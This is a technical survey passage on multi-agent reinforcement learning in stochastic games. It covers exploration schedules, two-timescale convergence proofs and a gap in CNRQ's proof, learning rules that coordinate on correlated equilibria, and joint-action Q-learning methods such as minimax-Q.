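An estimate can't improve if the agent never receives a sample for it. Suppose two drivers start with $v(B)=0$ and never crash. They never learn that the garage is worth nearly as much as $G$, so they continue to believe that a crash would leave them with no future payoff. They would therefore see no gain from disobeying a device that recommends mutual yielding with probability 0.96, although the highest probability at which obedience is actually in their interest is 0.78.

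Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of games. In the first, every state remains reachable whatever the agents do, while in the second, only some sequences of joint actions lead to a given state. Chicken with a costly crash is the second kind, so the drivers must explore to keep visiting the garage.

If exploration fades too fast, the drivers may stop trying some pairs of actions even though each driver keeps trying both of its own. Suppose each driver explores with probability $\delta_n=n^{-c}$ at stage $n$, choosing between the two actions with equal probability. Each driver explores infinitely often if $c\le 1$. But if both would otherwise yield, a crash requires both to explore and dare at the same stage, which has probability $\delta_n^2/4$. The sum of these probabilities over all stages is infinite only if $c\le 1/2$. With $c=0.7$, both drivers would keep trying daring forever,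 yet would crash only finitely many times. D'Andrea and Light find a similar effect on speed for their learning rule with fading exploration. The rate they guarantee depends on how many exploratory choices it may take to reach a state and action.

Estimating regrets from one's own payoffs puts a second limit on how fast exploration can fade. The variance of these estimates grows like $1/\delta_n=n^c$. The standard argument that the noise averages out requires the sum of $\eta_n^2 n^c$ to be finite, where $\eta_n$ is the step size for the regrets. This holds for any $c$ below 1 when $\eta_n=1/n$, but only for $c$ below 0.2 when $\eta_n=n^{-0.6}$. Exploration has to fade more slowly with larger steps because they average out less of the noise.

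An agent can avoid these limits by exploring at a fixed rate, but then a permanent error remains. For a two-agent zero-sum game, Ozdaglar and colleagues give a bound on this error in the estimated values:

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\,R}{\gamma\,(1-\gamma)^3}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the exploration probability, and $R$ is the sum of the two agents' largest absolute rewards for one stage. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is about $4{,}200\,\varepsilon$. True values lie between −10 and 10, so the bound is useful only if agents explore less than about 0.5% of the time. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

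### Comparable frequencies and two speeds

To converge, single-agent Q-learning needs each state-action pair to occur infinitely often, but the pairs may occur at very different rates. Tsitsiklis could allow this because the Bellman operator shrinks the largest error whichever entry the agent updates next. Learning rules that update at two speeds usually need stronger conditions.

Consider steps of $n^{-0.6}$ for regrets and $n^{-0.9}$ for Q-values. Both sequences have infinite sums, because their exponents don't exceed 1. Their squares are $n^{-1.2}$ and $n^{-1.8}$, which have finite sums. The ratio of the slow step to the fast one is

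$$\frac{n^{-0.9}}{n^{-0.6}}=n^{-0.3},$$

which tends to zero, though not quickly. It is 0.063 at $n=10{,}000$ and 0.016 at a million. The sums of the steps show the difference better. Between visits 10,000 and 20,000, the fast steps add up to about 32 and the slow ones to about 1.8. The regrets therefore have time to settle for the current Q-values before those values move very far.

The relative step sizes of two estimates can decide whether they converge. Let $x$ move at the rate $3y-x$ and $y$ at the rate $2y-x$. If $x$ is much faster, it stays close to $3y$, so $y$ moves at about the rate $2y-3y=-y$ and both go to zero. At equal speeds, they spiral outward. They converge only if $y$'s steps are less than half the size of $x$'s.

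The example assumes that both estimates use the same count $n$. In CNRQ, the regrets use the number of visits to a state, while each Q-value uses the number of times a particular joint action occurred there. Suppose a joint action occurred in only 100 of 10,000 visits. Its next Q-value step is $100^{-0.9}=0.016$, while the regret step is $10{,}000^{-0.6}=0.004$. The Q-value step is meant to be the smaller of the two, but here it is four times as large. To ensure that it becomes smaller in the long run, Ozdaglar and colleagues assume that each joint action's share of the visits stays above some positive number. If the share is $m$, the ratio of the Q-value step to the regret step is $m^{-0.9}n^{-0.3}$, which still tends to zero.

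### From noisy steps to a smooth path

These conditions let us replace the noisy recursion with a smooth path. For example, if the step sizes are $n^{-0.9}$ and we start at $n=10{,}000$, it takes almost 5,000 corrections for the steps to add up to 1. Each correction is tiny, so the average direction of movement changes only gradually. Their combined noise has a standard deviation only about 0.015 times that of a single sample.

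Over this stretch, the estimates therefore stay close to the solution of a differential equation,

$$\dot x=F(x)-x,$$

that starts from the same point. For any fixed length of stretch, the gap tends to zero as $n$ grows. A process with this property is called an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory.

With a regret rule, one agent's estimates don't determine what the others will do, so the equation becomes a differential inclusion, as in the one-state game. For the method to work, the set of possible directions at each point must be nonempty, bounded and convex. It needs to be convex because a process that switches rapidly between two directions in effect moves along their average. The set must also include the limits of the directions at nearby points. Where two actions are equally good, for example, it must include the directions that favour each of them.

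But following a smooth path doesn't guarantee convergence, because the path may never settle. For example, the solutions of $\dot x=y$, $\dot y=-x$ circle forever. A proof can rule this out with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every solution until the solution reaches the target set. The sum of squared positive regrets is such a function for regret matching with balanced flows. The target is then a global attractor, meaning that solutions approach it from every allowed starting point, and the noisy process approaches it too.

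For a rule with two speeds, the fast estimates must approach a global attractor when the slow ones are held fixed. We then assume that the fast estimates are always at this attractor, and the resulting equation or inclusion for the slow estimates must also have a global attractor. Perkins and Leslie allow the fast attractor to be a convex set instead of a point, if it satisfies some continuity conditions.

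Their own application has only one agent, which learns action values quickly and slowly shifts its policy toward the action with the highest value. With the policy frozen, the action values converge by the contraction argument. Shifting toward better actions never lowers the value of any state, so the total shortfall from the optimal values is a Lyapunov function for the policy. The Lyapunov argument fails with several agents, because one agent's improvement may lower another's value.

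### Correcting only the visited state

On the smooth path above, every estimate moves at every stage, but a real agent corrects only the estimate for the state it is in. Suppose drivers spend nine stages in $G$ for every one in $B$, with steps of $n^{-0.6}$, where $n$ counts visits to the state. Steps for $B$ are larger because it has fewer visits, but they occur less often, so the estimate for $B$ moves about 0.4 times as fast as the one for $G$.

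Earlier proofs described these relative speeds with a matrix $M(t)$ that changes over time, giving the equation $\dot x=M(t)F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is now the average direction itself. The matrix is usually unknown, which makes the equation hard to analyse. Perkins and Leslie replace it with a range. They show that, over long stretches, each component moves at between $\varepsilon$ and 1 times full speed, for some positive $\varepsilon$. So they use the inclusion

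$$\dot x_i\in[\varepsilon,1]\cdot F_i(x)\quad\text{for every component } i.$$

A Lyapunov function that decreases for all such speeds proves convergence, even if the actual speeds and $\varepsilon$ are unknown. The same argument applies when $F$ is a set of directions, as with regrets.

To get a positive $\varepsilon$, Perkins and Leslie assume that the sequence of updated components behaves like a Markov chain that can get from any component to any other, whatever the current estimates are. The chance of each transition must also change smoothly with the estimates. In their application, the agent ensures this by giving every action at least a fixed minimum probability. D'Andrea and Light had to develop a new two-speed analysis because exploration that fades to zero provides no such minimum. CNRQ explores at a fixed rate, so it can use Perkins and Leslie's result.

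### Testing CNRQ's proof

Hakami and Dehghan apply this framework in two steps, with the Lagrange multipliers on the cost limits held fixed. The first step also fixes the Q-values, so each state has a fixed auxiliary game. The positive regrets shrink, and the record of play approaches the correlated equilibria of these games, up to the effect of exploration. This step is sound because, for fixed Q-values, the set of equilibria is convex and has the continuity that Perkins and Leslie require. All the regrets for a state also move at the same relative speed, so the Lyapunov argument still holds when the updates are asynchronous.

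In the second step, the Q-values move slowly while play stays at equilibrium. Let $\Pi^{ce}(Q)$ be the set of joint policies that are correlated equilibria for the table $Q$ in every state, and let $H(Q,\pi)$ be the Bellman operator that uses policy $\pi$ to value the next state. Apart from the relative speeds, the inclusion is

$$\dot Q\in\{H(Q,\pi)-Q:\ \pi\in\Pi^{ce}(Q)\}.$$

Hakami and Dehghan prove that $H(\cdot,\pi)$ is a contraction for any fixed $\pi$, and conclude that the Q-values converge. But $\pi$ isn't fixed here, because the set $\Pi^{ce}(Q)$ moves as $Q$ changes. If $\pi$ is an equilibrium for $Q$ and $\pi'$ one for $Q'$, the best general bound for agent $i$ is

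$$\max|H_i(Q,\pi)-H_i(Q',\pi')|\le\gamma\max|Q_i-Q_i'|+\gamma\max_s\Big|\sum_a[\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)]\,Q_i'(s,a)\Big|.$$

The contraction argument covers only the first term. The second can be large even when the two tables are almost identical.

For example, suppose agent 2 alone chooses between L and R in some state. Agent 1's Q-value is 10 for L and 0 for R, while agent 2's values are 5.01 and 5.00. In the only equilibrium agent 2 plays L, so the state is worth 10 to agent 1. If agent 2's value for L falls to 4.99, agent 2 plays R and the state is worth 0 to agent 1. This change of 0.02 in one entry changes agent 1's target for the previous state by as much as $0.9\times 10=9$, whereas a contraction would allow a change of at most 0.018.

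The lemma states that the Q-values have a unique global attractor, but different equilibria can have different Q-values, which is a simpler sign that something is missing. In Chicken with a costly crash, $G$ is worth 70, 50 or 20 to a driver, depending on the equilibrium. Even if the set of equilibria is fixed, play could keep moving within it, changing the Q-values.

For general-sum games, CNRQ's convergence theorem therefore assumes that the slow inclusion, with its moving equilibrium set, has a global attractor made up of stationary correlated equilibria and their Q-values. Perkins and Leslie's convergence result requires a global attractor, and the contraction lemma doesn't establish one. The proof for the prices, the slowest part of the algorithm, also depends on this assumption because it takes play and Q-values to have already converged for each fixed price.

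The gap in the proof leaves open whether CNRQ's Q-values cycle in some games, but it doesn't prove that CNRQ fails.

Learning can work even when the equilibria move. *Distributed Tracking of Correlated Equilibria in Regime Switching Noncooperative Games* (Namvar Gharehshiran, Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2013) shows that agents can track a set of correlated equilibria as the game changes at random, using a regret rule with constant steps and exchanging information with each other. That game changes independently of the agents' play, whereas in CNRQ the agents' own play changes the Q-values, which change the equilibria, which in turn change play.

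### Where the missing assumption holds

With a single agent, the value of the next state is the highest Q-value in that state. If no Q-value changes by more than 0.02, neither does the highest one, so the contraction holds even when the best action switches.

Similarly, in a two-agent, one-stage zero-sum game, an agent gets the same payoff in every correlated equilibrium. This payoff, called the value of the game, can't change by more than the largest change in any payoff in the game. In CNRQ without cost limits, both agents evaluate the same record of play, so the sum of their Q-values shrinks to zero and the auxiliary games become zero-sum. The assumption then holds, up to the error from exploration.

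The proof is harder if each agent values the next state by its own best response, as in a two-speed version of fictitious play, where each agent chooses the best action against the record of the other's past actions. The agents' estimates may then fail to sum to zero, even though the true values do. Ozdaglar and colleagues handle this with a Lyapunov function. It equals the sum of the two best-response values in a state minus $\lambda$ times the largest deviation of the Q-values from zero-sum, or zero if that difference is negative. If $\lambda>1$, the function goes to zero on the fast timescale, so the next state adds at most $\lambda\gamma$ times the old deviation to the new one. The deviation therefore shrinks if $\lambda$ is also less than $1/\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.9$, any $\lambda$ between 1 and 1.11 satisfies both conditions.

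In games where all agents share the same reward, the single-agent argument would apply if the agents always chose the joint action with the highest common Q-value. But regret matching can settle on an inferior equilibrium, so the contraction isn't guaranteed.

The assumption isn't needed if actions don't affect the state, because the correlated equilibria in each state then depend only on the rewards there. This is true of Hakami and Dehghan's uplink simulation with fixed prices, so we can't infer from good results in that scenario whether the assumption holds elsewhere.

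No comparable argument covers general-sum games in which actions affect the state. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that such games have no unique equilibrium value to replace the zero-sum value in the Bellman update.

### When the others' actions are unseen

Own-payoff feedback makes some conditions easier to meet. An agent needs samples only for each of its own actions in each state, not for every joint action. But the agents must still reach every state, which may require several of them to explore at once.

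Exploration becomes more important because it also controls the noise in the estimated regrets. This noise imposes the second limit on how fast exploration may fade.

The estimates for different actions can also move at different speeds. If a driver yields with probability 0.9 and corrects only the estimate for the action just played, the estimate for yielding moves nine times as fast on average as the one for daring. Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games*, discuss a rule that divides each correction by the probability of the action. Both estimates then move at the same average speed, but each correction to the estimate for daring is ten times the normal step. Their own method includes a penalty that keeps the probabilities away from zero. With this method, players who see only their own payoffs come close to Nash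 equilibria in one-state potential games, where a single function measures every player's gain from changing its action.

The order of the update speeds may also have to change. A Q-value for a joint action specifies what every agent does at the current stage, so it can update more slowly than the policies. But a Q-value for an agent's own action averages over what the others are doing now, so if it updates more slowly than their policies, it reflects policies they no longer use. The own-payoff loop avoids this problem by storing only one value per state and estimating regrets directly from the payoffs, so it can keep CNRQ's order, in which regrets update faster than values.

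D'Andrea and Light use a different algorithm for each kind of feedback. One learns continuously and requires observations of every agent's actions. The other uses only each agent's own payoffs and keeps all policies fixed within each episode, so the agents' returns in that episode come from a single joint policy.

The own-payoff loop faces the same main obstacle as CNRQ. Its estimated regrets are correct on average, so with fixed values they lead play toward the same sets of equilibria. When the values change, those sets change too, and a convergence proof would again need a global attractor for the slow inclusion.

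## How can separate learners settle on the same equilibrium?

CNRQ's convergence proof has a gap partly because play could keep moving among equilibria with different Q-values. If the agents settled on one equilibrium, their value estimates would have a fixed target. Low regret doesn't make them settle, so they need some other way to coordinate. The published methods range from rules that use only each agent's own payoffs to rules in which the agents send each other messages. Nearly all have been analysed only for one-state games.

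### Low regret allows every equilibrium

Vanishing external regret leads to the set of CCEs. Monnot and Piliouras prove a converse in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*. For any CCE of a finite one-state game, there are learning rules with vanishing regret that converge to exactly that CCE when players use them against each other.

In this construction, the players write the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) as a list of joint actions and play through it repeatedly. If anyone departs from the list, the others switch permanently to an ordinary no-regret rule. Nobody builds up regret while everyone follows the list, because it represents a CCE, and the no-regret rule limits regret afterwards.

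In Chicken, the drivers could cycle through the three outcomes of the 1/3 device and average 5 each. They could also cycle through nine rounds that reproduce the mixed Nash equilibrium, with four mutual yields, two rounds of each outcome where only one driver yields, and one crash. They would then average only 4.67 each. Both cycles leave the drivers without regret in the long run, so a guarantee of low regret doesn't determine which one they will follow.

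The choice of equilibrium can greatly affect the players' total cost. Monnot and Piliouras find that with two players and two actions each, the total cost in the best Nash equilibrium can be close to 1.5 times that in the best CCE, and in larger games the ratio has no limit. But the worst CCE can also be much worse than the worst Nash equilibrium. In ten million random two-by-two games, the best Nash equilibrium and the best CCE usually had the same cost, so large gains from correlation are probably uncommon in games this small.

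### Taking turns without a signal

Players who randomise independently can't produce a correlated distribution in any single round. If two drivers yield with probabilities $x$ and $y$, they crash with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$. That probability is zero only if one driver is certain to yield. The drivers therefore can't reproduce the 1/3 device, which never recommends a crash but lets each driver dare a third of the time.

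Over several rounds, however, the drivers can take turns. Suppose they repeat a four-round cycle in which both yield twice, then one dares while the other yields, then they swap roles. Both yield in half the rounds, and each driver dares alone in a quarter of them. These frequencies match the best correlated equilibrium of Chicken, which gives each driver an average of 5.25 per round.

*Selecting efficient correlated equilibria through distributed learning* (Marden, 2017) gives a learning rule in which each player uses only their own payoffs. Under this rule, the record of play matches a coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff "a very high proportion of the time". A variant does the same for correlated equilibria. The theorem covers all finite one-state games with generic payoffs, which excludes games with coincidences such as exact ties.

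In *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015) explain that the rule achieves this through fixed cycles. In one of their examples, two players have three actions each, and the only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of about 1/3. With high probability, Marden's rule leads the players into a cycle of six joint actions that gives each a payoff of about 1/2.

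Earlier rules of this type had different targets. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) gives a rule that leads to the joint action with the highest total payoff, whether or not it is an equilibrium. *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* (Pradelski and Young) gives one that selects the best Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises, in games that have such an equilibrium. In Chicken, if we adjust the payoffs slightly to avoid ties, the first rule would favour mutual yielding (a total of 12) and the second a lopsided outcome (a total of 9). Marden's target lies between them, with a total of 10.5.

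Because a cycle is predictable, a driver who noticed the four-round pattern could dare whenever both were due to yield, and earn 7 instead of 6. Borowski and colleagues also worry about opponents outside the group. A team playing against another may need to randomise jointly so that the other team can't anticipate its next move.

### A coin that both drivers can see

A common random signal lets agents correlate their actions within a round, even if the signal carries no information about the game. Cigler and Faltings (2011), in *Reaching Correlated Equilibria Through Multi-agent Learning*, call this a "stupid" signal and suggest that wireless devices could get one from noise on some frequency. The agents learn which action to take for each value of the signal.

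In the game, $N$ agents compete for $C$ channels, with $C\le N$. A successful transmission has a payoff of 1, a collision has a negative payoff, and staying silent has a payoff of 0. Before each round, all agents see the same random integer from a set of $K$ values. Each agent has a table that lists a channel or silence for every value. After a collision, an agent changes its entry for the current value to silence with probability $p$. An agent that stayed silent listens to a random channel and, if that channel was free, enters it in the table for the current value.

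We can apply the same rule to Chicken, with a coin as the signal. At first, both drivers dare on heads and tails. When they crash on heads, each has a 1/2 probability of switching its heads action to yielding. If both switch, they both yield the next time the coin lands heads, and then both go back to daring. Once only one of them has switched, neither changes its heads action again. Reaching that point takes 2.5 heads on average.

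The drivers learn what to do on tails separately from what to do on heads. There is an even chance that a different driver dares on tails than on heads, in which case they take turns at random and average 4.5 each. Otherwise the same driver always dares. More signal values make such lopsided results less likely. With 20 values, each driver dares on 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2.

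In Chicken, this rule needs only each driver's own payoffs as feedback. A driver who yields receives 6 if the other yielded and 2 if the other dared. In the channel game, an agent that stays silent receives 0 whatever the others do, so the agents also have to listen.

Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected number of rounds until every table stops changing is at most of the order of

$$K^2\,\frac{C}{1-p}\left[C+\frac{1}{p}\log N\right].$$

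The factor $K^2$ arises because each value comes up in only one round out of $K$, and the proof adds up the waiting times for all $K$ values. The tables eventually stop changing for good, so this is convergence in the ordinary sense, unlike the "most of the time" guarantees.

There is a trade-off between fairness and speed. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when all agents get equal shares. For their rule it is

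$$\frac{CK}{CK+N-C}.$$

With 64 agents and one channel, the fairness index is 0.50 for 64 signal values and 0.98 for 4,096. But this increase in $K$, the number of signal values, also multiplies the bound on the waiting time by 4,096. In simulations, the allocation was fairer when agents that already had many signal values backed off more readily, although one version of this rule took much longer to converge.

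The rule finds a Nash equilibrium for each signal value. This outcome is efficient in the channel game, because every channel is always in use. In Chicken, the players' payoffs total only 9, because mutual yielding isn't a Nash equilibrium.

*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* tries a similar approach with neural networks. The 2021 paper gives the agents arbitrary integers that repeat periodically, and measures how strongly the integers influence their actions. It cautions that the method is not a complete solution, even for the problem it studies.

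### Content and discontent agents

Borowski and colleagues use a common signal, a random number between 0 and 1 drawn each round, to reach more efficient patterns in one-state games. A strategy divides this range into a limited number of equal intervals and assigns an action to each. With four intervals, one driver could assign them yield, yield, yield, dare, in order, and the other yield, yield, dare, yield. Their joint actions then have the same frequencies as in the four-round cycle, but nobody can predict the next round's actions before seeing the signal.

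To find such strategies, each agent keeps a baseline strategy and a mood, which is either content or discontent. Time is divided into periods with three phases:

1. **Evaluation.** Every agent plays its baseline and records its average payoff.
2. **Trial.** A content agent usually keeps its baseline, but with a small probability $\varepsilon^c$ it tries one fixed action throughout the phase, ignoring the signal. A discontent agent picks any strategy at random.
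3. **Acceptance.** A content agent that experimented keeps the new action only if it paid more than the baseline by a margin $\delta$. A discontent agent plays its trial strategy again.

Each agent then updates its mood. A content agent that didn't experiment becomes discontent if its payoff has fallen by more than $\delta$, which happens when another agent's change has hurt it. Even if its payoff hasn't fallen, it becomes discontent with the very small probability $\varepsilon^{2c}$. A content agent that experimented stays content. With probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, a discontent agent becomes content and adopts the strategy as its baseline, where $u$ is its average payoff in the acceptance phase, on a scale from 0 to 1.

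This last step favours high total payoffs. If all $n$ agents are discontent, the probability that they all become content with their current strategies is

$$\prod_i\varepsilon^{1-u_i}=\varepsilon^{\,n-\sum_i u_i}.$$

If we divide the payoffs in Chicken by 7 and take $\varepsilon=0.01$, the probability is 0.27 for mutual yielding, 0.10 for the best correlated equilibrium and 0.04 for a lopsided outcome. No agent needs to know the total payoff, because each agent's random choice contributes one factor to this probability.

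Experiments make the agents abandon patterns that aren't equilibria. If both drivers always yield, one of them will eventually try daring, gain from it and keep doing it. This lowers the other driver's payoff, so that driver becomes discontent and starts trying random strategies, which soon makes the first driver discontent too, and the search starts again. In a CCE, no fixed action gives a higher payoff than the baseline, so a single experiment changes nothing. The agents leave the equilibrium only after a much rarer event, such as two simultaneous experiments or a spontaneous change of mood.

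With $c=2.5$, the chance per period of leaving mutual yielding is on the order of $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-10}$ for the best correlated equilibrium. The drivers reach mutual yielding 2.7 times as easily as the equilibrium, but they stay in the equilibrium about 100,000 times as long. The rule requires $c>n$ so that this difference in stability outweighs any difference in total payoff. CCEs are about equally stable, so total payoff determines which one the learners settle on.

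### What "most of the time" means

Borowski and colleagues prove that for any probability below 1, say 99%, a small enough $\varepsilon$ ensures that at every sufficiently late time, the agents are playing the best available CCE with at least that probability. They still leave it occasionally, however long they have been learning. Making this rarer requires a smaller $\varepsilon$ from the start, which slows the search.

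The theorem also assumes that, whatever everyone is playing, any group of agents can change the payoff of someone outside it by changing its own actions. Otherwise a discontent agent might never disturb a content one. Chicken satisfies this condition, but the channel game doesn't, because a silent agent always gets 0.

In a simulation with two players, the best CCE alternates at random between two joint actions and pays each player 0.8. Over the second half of 20 runs, the players spent 9% of the time in this CCE with $\varepsilon=0.15$, 16% with 0.1, 84% with 0.015 and 87% with 0.01. Borowski and colleagues didn't try smaller values because they slow convergence significantly.

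Each phase must be long enough to give accurate average payoffs, so the prescribed length is $1/\delta^{\,nc+1}$ rounds, rounded up. The theorem requires $\delta=\varepsilon$, but the simulation used $\delta=0.14$ to shorten the phases. Even then, a period for two players takes at least 56,000 rounds. The 100,000 iterations in each run must therefore be periods, which would total over five billion rounds. With ten players and the same $\delta$, a single phase would take more than $10^{86}$ rounds.

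Some of the difficulty of finding good equilibria is unavoidable. Monnot and Piliouras cite a proof by Barman and Ligett that, in games with many players and a compact description, it is NP-hard to compute a CCE with a higher total payoff than the worst one. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) uses computational lower bounds to rule out fast convergence to near-optimal equilibria, even if the players know the whole game and can fully coordinate. Such bounds rely on unproved assumptions about which problems lack fast algorithms.

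The simulated pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. On half of the signal values, the row player gets 0.75 but could get 1 by switching to another action. Content agents never discover this because they test only fixed actions, and always playing that other action would yield just 0.5. Borowski and colleagues say that a mild variant of the rule could reach correlated equilibria instead.

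Even that wouldn't fully solve the problem, because both players see the signal. In Chicken, a driver who has learned the other's strategy can tell from the signal when the other will yield, and can then dare. The 1/3 device avoids this by telling each driver only its own recommendation. If agents can respond freely to a public signal, they must play a Nash equilibrium for each value of the signal, or at least one will have a reason to deviate. The rule of Cigler and Faltings meets this condition.

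### Recommendations drawn from past play

*Learning a Correlated Equilibrium with Perturbed Regret Minimization* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) adds a device that draws a joint action from the record of past play and recommends to each player their part of it. The device doesn't need to calculate an equilibrium. Meanwhile, the players use regret minimisation to bring the record closer to the set of correlated equilibria.

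Under regret matching alone, the frequencies of joint actions drift away from the 1/3 device. This drift stops if the drivers obey recommendations drawn from the record of past play, because each joint action's probability then equals its past frequency, so on average the frequencies don't change. For example, if mutual yielding made up a third of the first 1,000 rounds and everyone obeyed from then on, its long-run share would differ from a third by only about 0.015 (one standard deviation). The frequencies would settle close to where they were when the drivers began to obey, so this method would stabilise an equilibrium but wouldn't favour a good one.

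That argument assumes that the players obey, but they have a reason to obey only once they are close enough to an equilibrium. Boufous and colleagues do not prove that play converges to a single approximate correlated equilibrium, though their numerical experiments on one-state games support it. In further simulations, an adaptive version handled players joining or leaving. The device has to observe everyone's actions and send private messages, so the method requires much more than own-payoff feedback.

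### One bit per agent in a game with states

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) extends the idea of content and discontent agents to general discounted stochastic games. Each agent observes the state and its own actions and rewards, and can broadcast one bit at the end of every exploration phase. Each phase lasts many stages of the game.

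At the start of a phase, each agent randomly picks a pure stationary policy, which assigns a fixed action to each state. It follows this policy throughout the phase, with a little random exploration. Since no agent changes its policy during the phase, each can use its own rewards to estimate both the value $U_i$ of its policy and the value of its best response to the others.

If the policy falls short of the best response by more than a chosen tolerance, the agent broadcasts 0 ("discontent"). Otherwise it broadcasts 1 ("content") with probability $\xi^{\,C_i-U_i}$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and $C_i$ is at least as large as any value the agent could obtain. When all agents broadcast 1, each adds one to its count for the policy it just played. After the last exploration phase, each agent commits to the policy with its highest count.

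In the example of the two fishing fleets, both fishing lightly and both fishing hard are equilibria. Starting with plentiful fish, each fleet's value is 30 if both fish lightly and 26.3 if both fish hard. Let $C_i=30$ and $\xi=0.8$, and ignore estimation errors and the effect of exploration. When both fish lightly, both always broadcast 1. When both fish hard, each broadcasts 1 with probability 0.44, so both broadcast 1 with probability 0.19. If one fishes lightly and the other hard, neither is playing a best response, and both broadcast 0. In 1,000 phases, each combination occurs about 250 times, so light fishing gets a count of about 250 and hard fishing about 48. Both fleets then commit to light fishing, though neither knows the other's earnings.

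Separate counts can produce a mismatch when a policy belongs to several equilibria. Suppose the best equilibrium pairs A with X and gets 40 joint endorsements, while B with Y and B with Z get 30 each. Agent 1 counts 40 for A and 60 for B, so it commits to B. Agent 2 counts 40 for X and 30 each for Y and Z, so it commits to X. They then play B with X, which nobody endorsed. To prevent this, Kiremitci and colleagues require one equilibrium to be strictly best, and $\xi$ to be small enough that this equilibrium gets more endorsements than all the others combined. For the fleets, $\xi$ must be below 0.91.

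Exploration within a phase can also change which policies are equilibria. If one fleet fishes hard more than 15.6% of the time, the other does better by always fishing hard than by always fishing lightly. A fleet whose policy is to fish lightly would exceed this limit if it explored more than 31% of the time, choosing evenly between the two actions. Both fleets fishing lightly would then no longer be an equilibrium.

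Kiremitci and colleagues measure the agents' loss by how far their total value falls short of that of the best equilibrium, added up over $T$ stages. They prove that its expected value is at most

$$C_1+C_2\log T+\bar C\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate within phases and the other constants depend on the game and the settings. The logarithm reflects the number of exploration phases needed to make a wrong commitment unlikely. The last term covers the possibility that exploration makes the wrong equilibrium look best, and it grows in proportion to $T$. If exploration is rare enough not to change which equilibrium is best, this loss doesn't occur. A second version of the algorithm, which keeps alternating between exploration and exploitation, has a bound of the same form. Its agents also broadcast whether they want to explore.

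The method takes many stages because it samples entire policies. Simulations with three agents, three states and three actions each had 19,683 joint policies. To select an equilibrium, the agents explored for a million phases of 250 stages each, enough to try each joint policy about 51 times. Averaged over 50 runs, the total value of the policies they would have committed to rose toward that of the best equilibrium. With five states, there would be 14.3 million joint policies, so trying each one as often would take 729 times as many phases. The number of phases that the theorem requires grows even faster, roughly with the square of the number of joint policies.

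The equilibria are also pure stationary Nash equilibria, within the chosen tolerance, rather than correlated ones. In Chicken with a large penalty for crashing, the method can therefore reach only the unequal outcomes, where one driver gets 70 and the other gets 20.

Adding a common coin to the state would allow some correlation, because a pure policy could then depend on the coin. Taking turns would become an equilibrium, worth about 45 to each driver. Its total value is the same as that of the lopsided outcomes, but Kiremitci and colleagues also allow agents to maximise the product of their values, which is higher for taking turns (about 2,000) than for a lopsided outcome (1,400). The drivers would still need a way to break the tie between daring on heads and daring on tails, such as slightly unequal weights in the objective. Because both drivers see the coin, they couldn't reach the 5.67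 per stage that a device with private recommendations can give each of them.

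## How does the approach compare with multi-agent Q-learning?

Much of the research on learning in stochastic games builds on Q-learning rather than regret. One group of methods stores a Q-value for every joint action and solves a small game at each update. This lets the agents aim for a particular kind of equilibrium, but they have to see each other's actions. In the other group, each agent stores values only for its own actions, so it can learn from its own payoffs alone. These independent learners converge in some important classes of games, but to Nash equilibria rather than correlated ones.

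### Solving a game at every update

The joint-action methods share one Bellman update. After the agents play the joint action $a$ in state $s$ and reach $s'$, agent $i$ makes the correction

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r_i+\gamma\,V_i(s')-Q_i(s,a)\big].$$

The methods differ in how they calculate $V_i(s')$ from the Q-values stored for $s'$.

In 1994, Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced minimax-Q for two agents with opposite rewards. The agent assumes that its opponent will respond as harmfully as possible, and looks for the action probabilities that guarantee it the most:

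$$V(s')=\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s',a,o).$$

Here $o$ is the opponent's action. A linear program solves this by finding the largest number $v$ such that some $\pi$ gives an expected Q-value of at least $v$ against every $o$. The agent has to see the opponent's actions but not the opponent's rewards, which are the negatives of its own. Ozdaglar and colleagues report that minimax-Q converges with probability one to the equilibrium Q-values if every joint action keeps occurring in every state.

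Littman tested the method in a simplified soccer game on a grid of four by five squares. Each player moves one square or stands still, and loses the ball by running into the other player. A clever defender can block any predictable attacker forever, so the attacker has to randomise. Littman trained two players with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. One player of each type trained against a random opponent, and the other against a second learner of the same type. Littman then froze their policies and measured how often they won:

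| Training | Against a random player | Against a hand-built player | Against a challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, minimax-Q opponent | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, Q-learning opponent | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The challengers were new Q-learners, each trained to beat one frozen policy. Neither policy from ordinary Q-learning could score against its challenger, because Q-learning looks for a deterministic policy and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. A fully trained minimax-Q player should break even against any challenger, so the results of 35% and 37.5% suggest that a million steps were too few. Littman attributes the 76.3% in the last row to luck, because that player's defence happened to be perfect against the hand-built opponent.

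### Friends, foes and Nash equilibria

The minimax value is too pessimistic when the agents' interests aren't directly opposed. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) proposed that each agent classify every other agent in advance as a friend or foe. The agent uses the minimax value with a foe and its own highest Q-value over all joint actions with a friend, assuming the friend will help it achieve that value.

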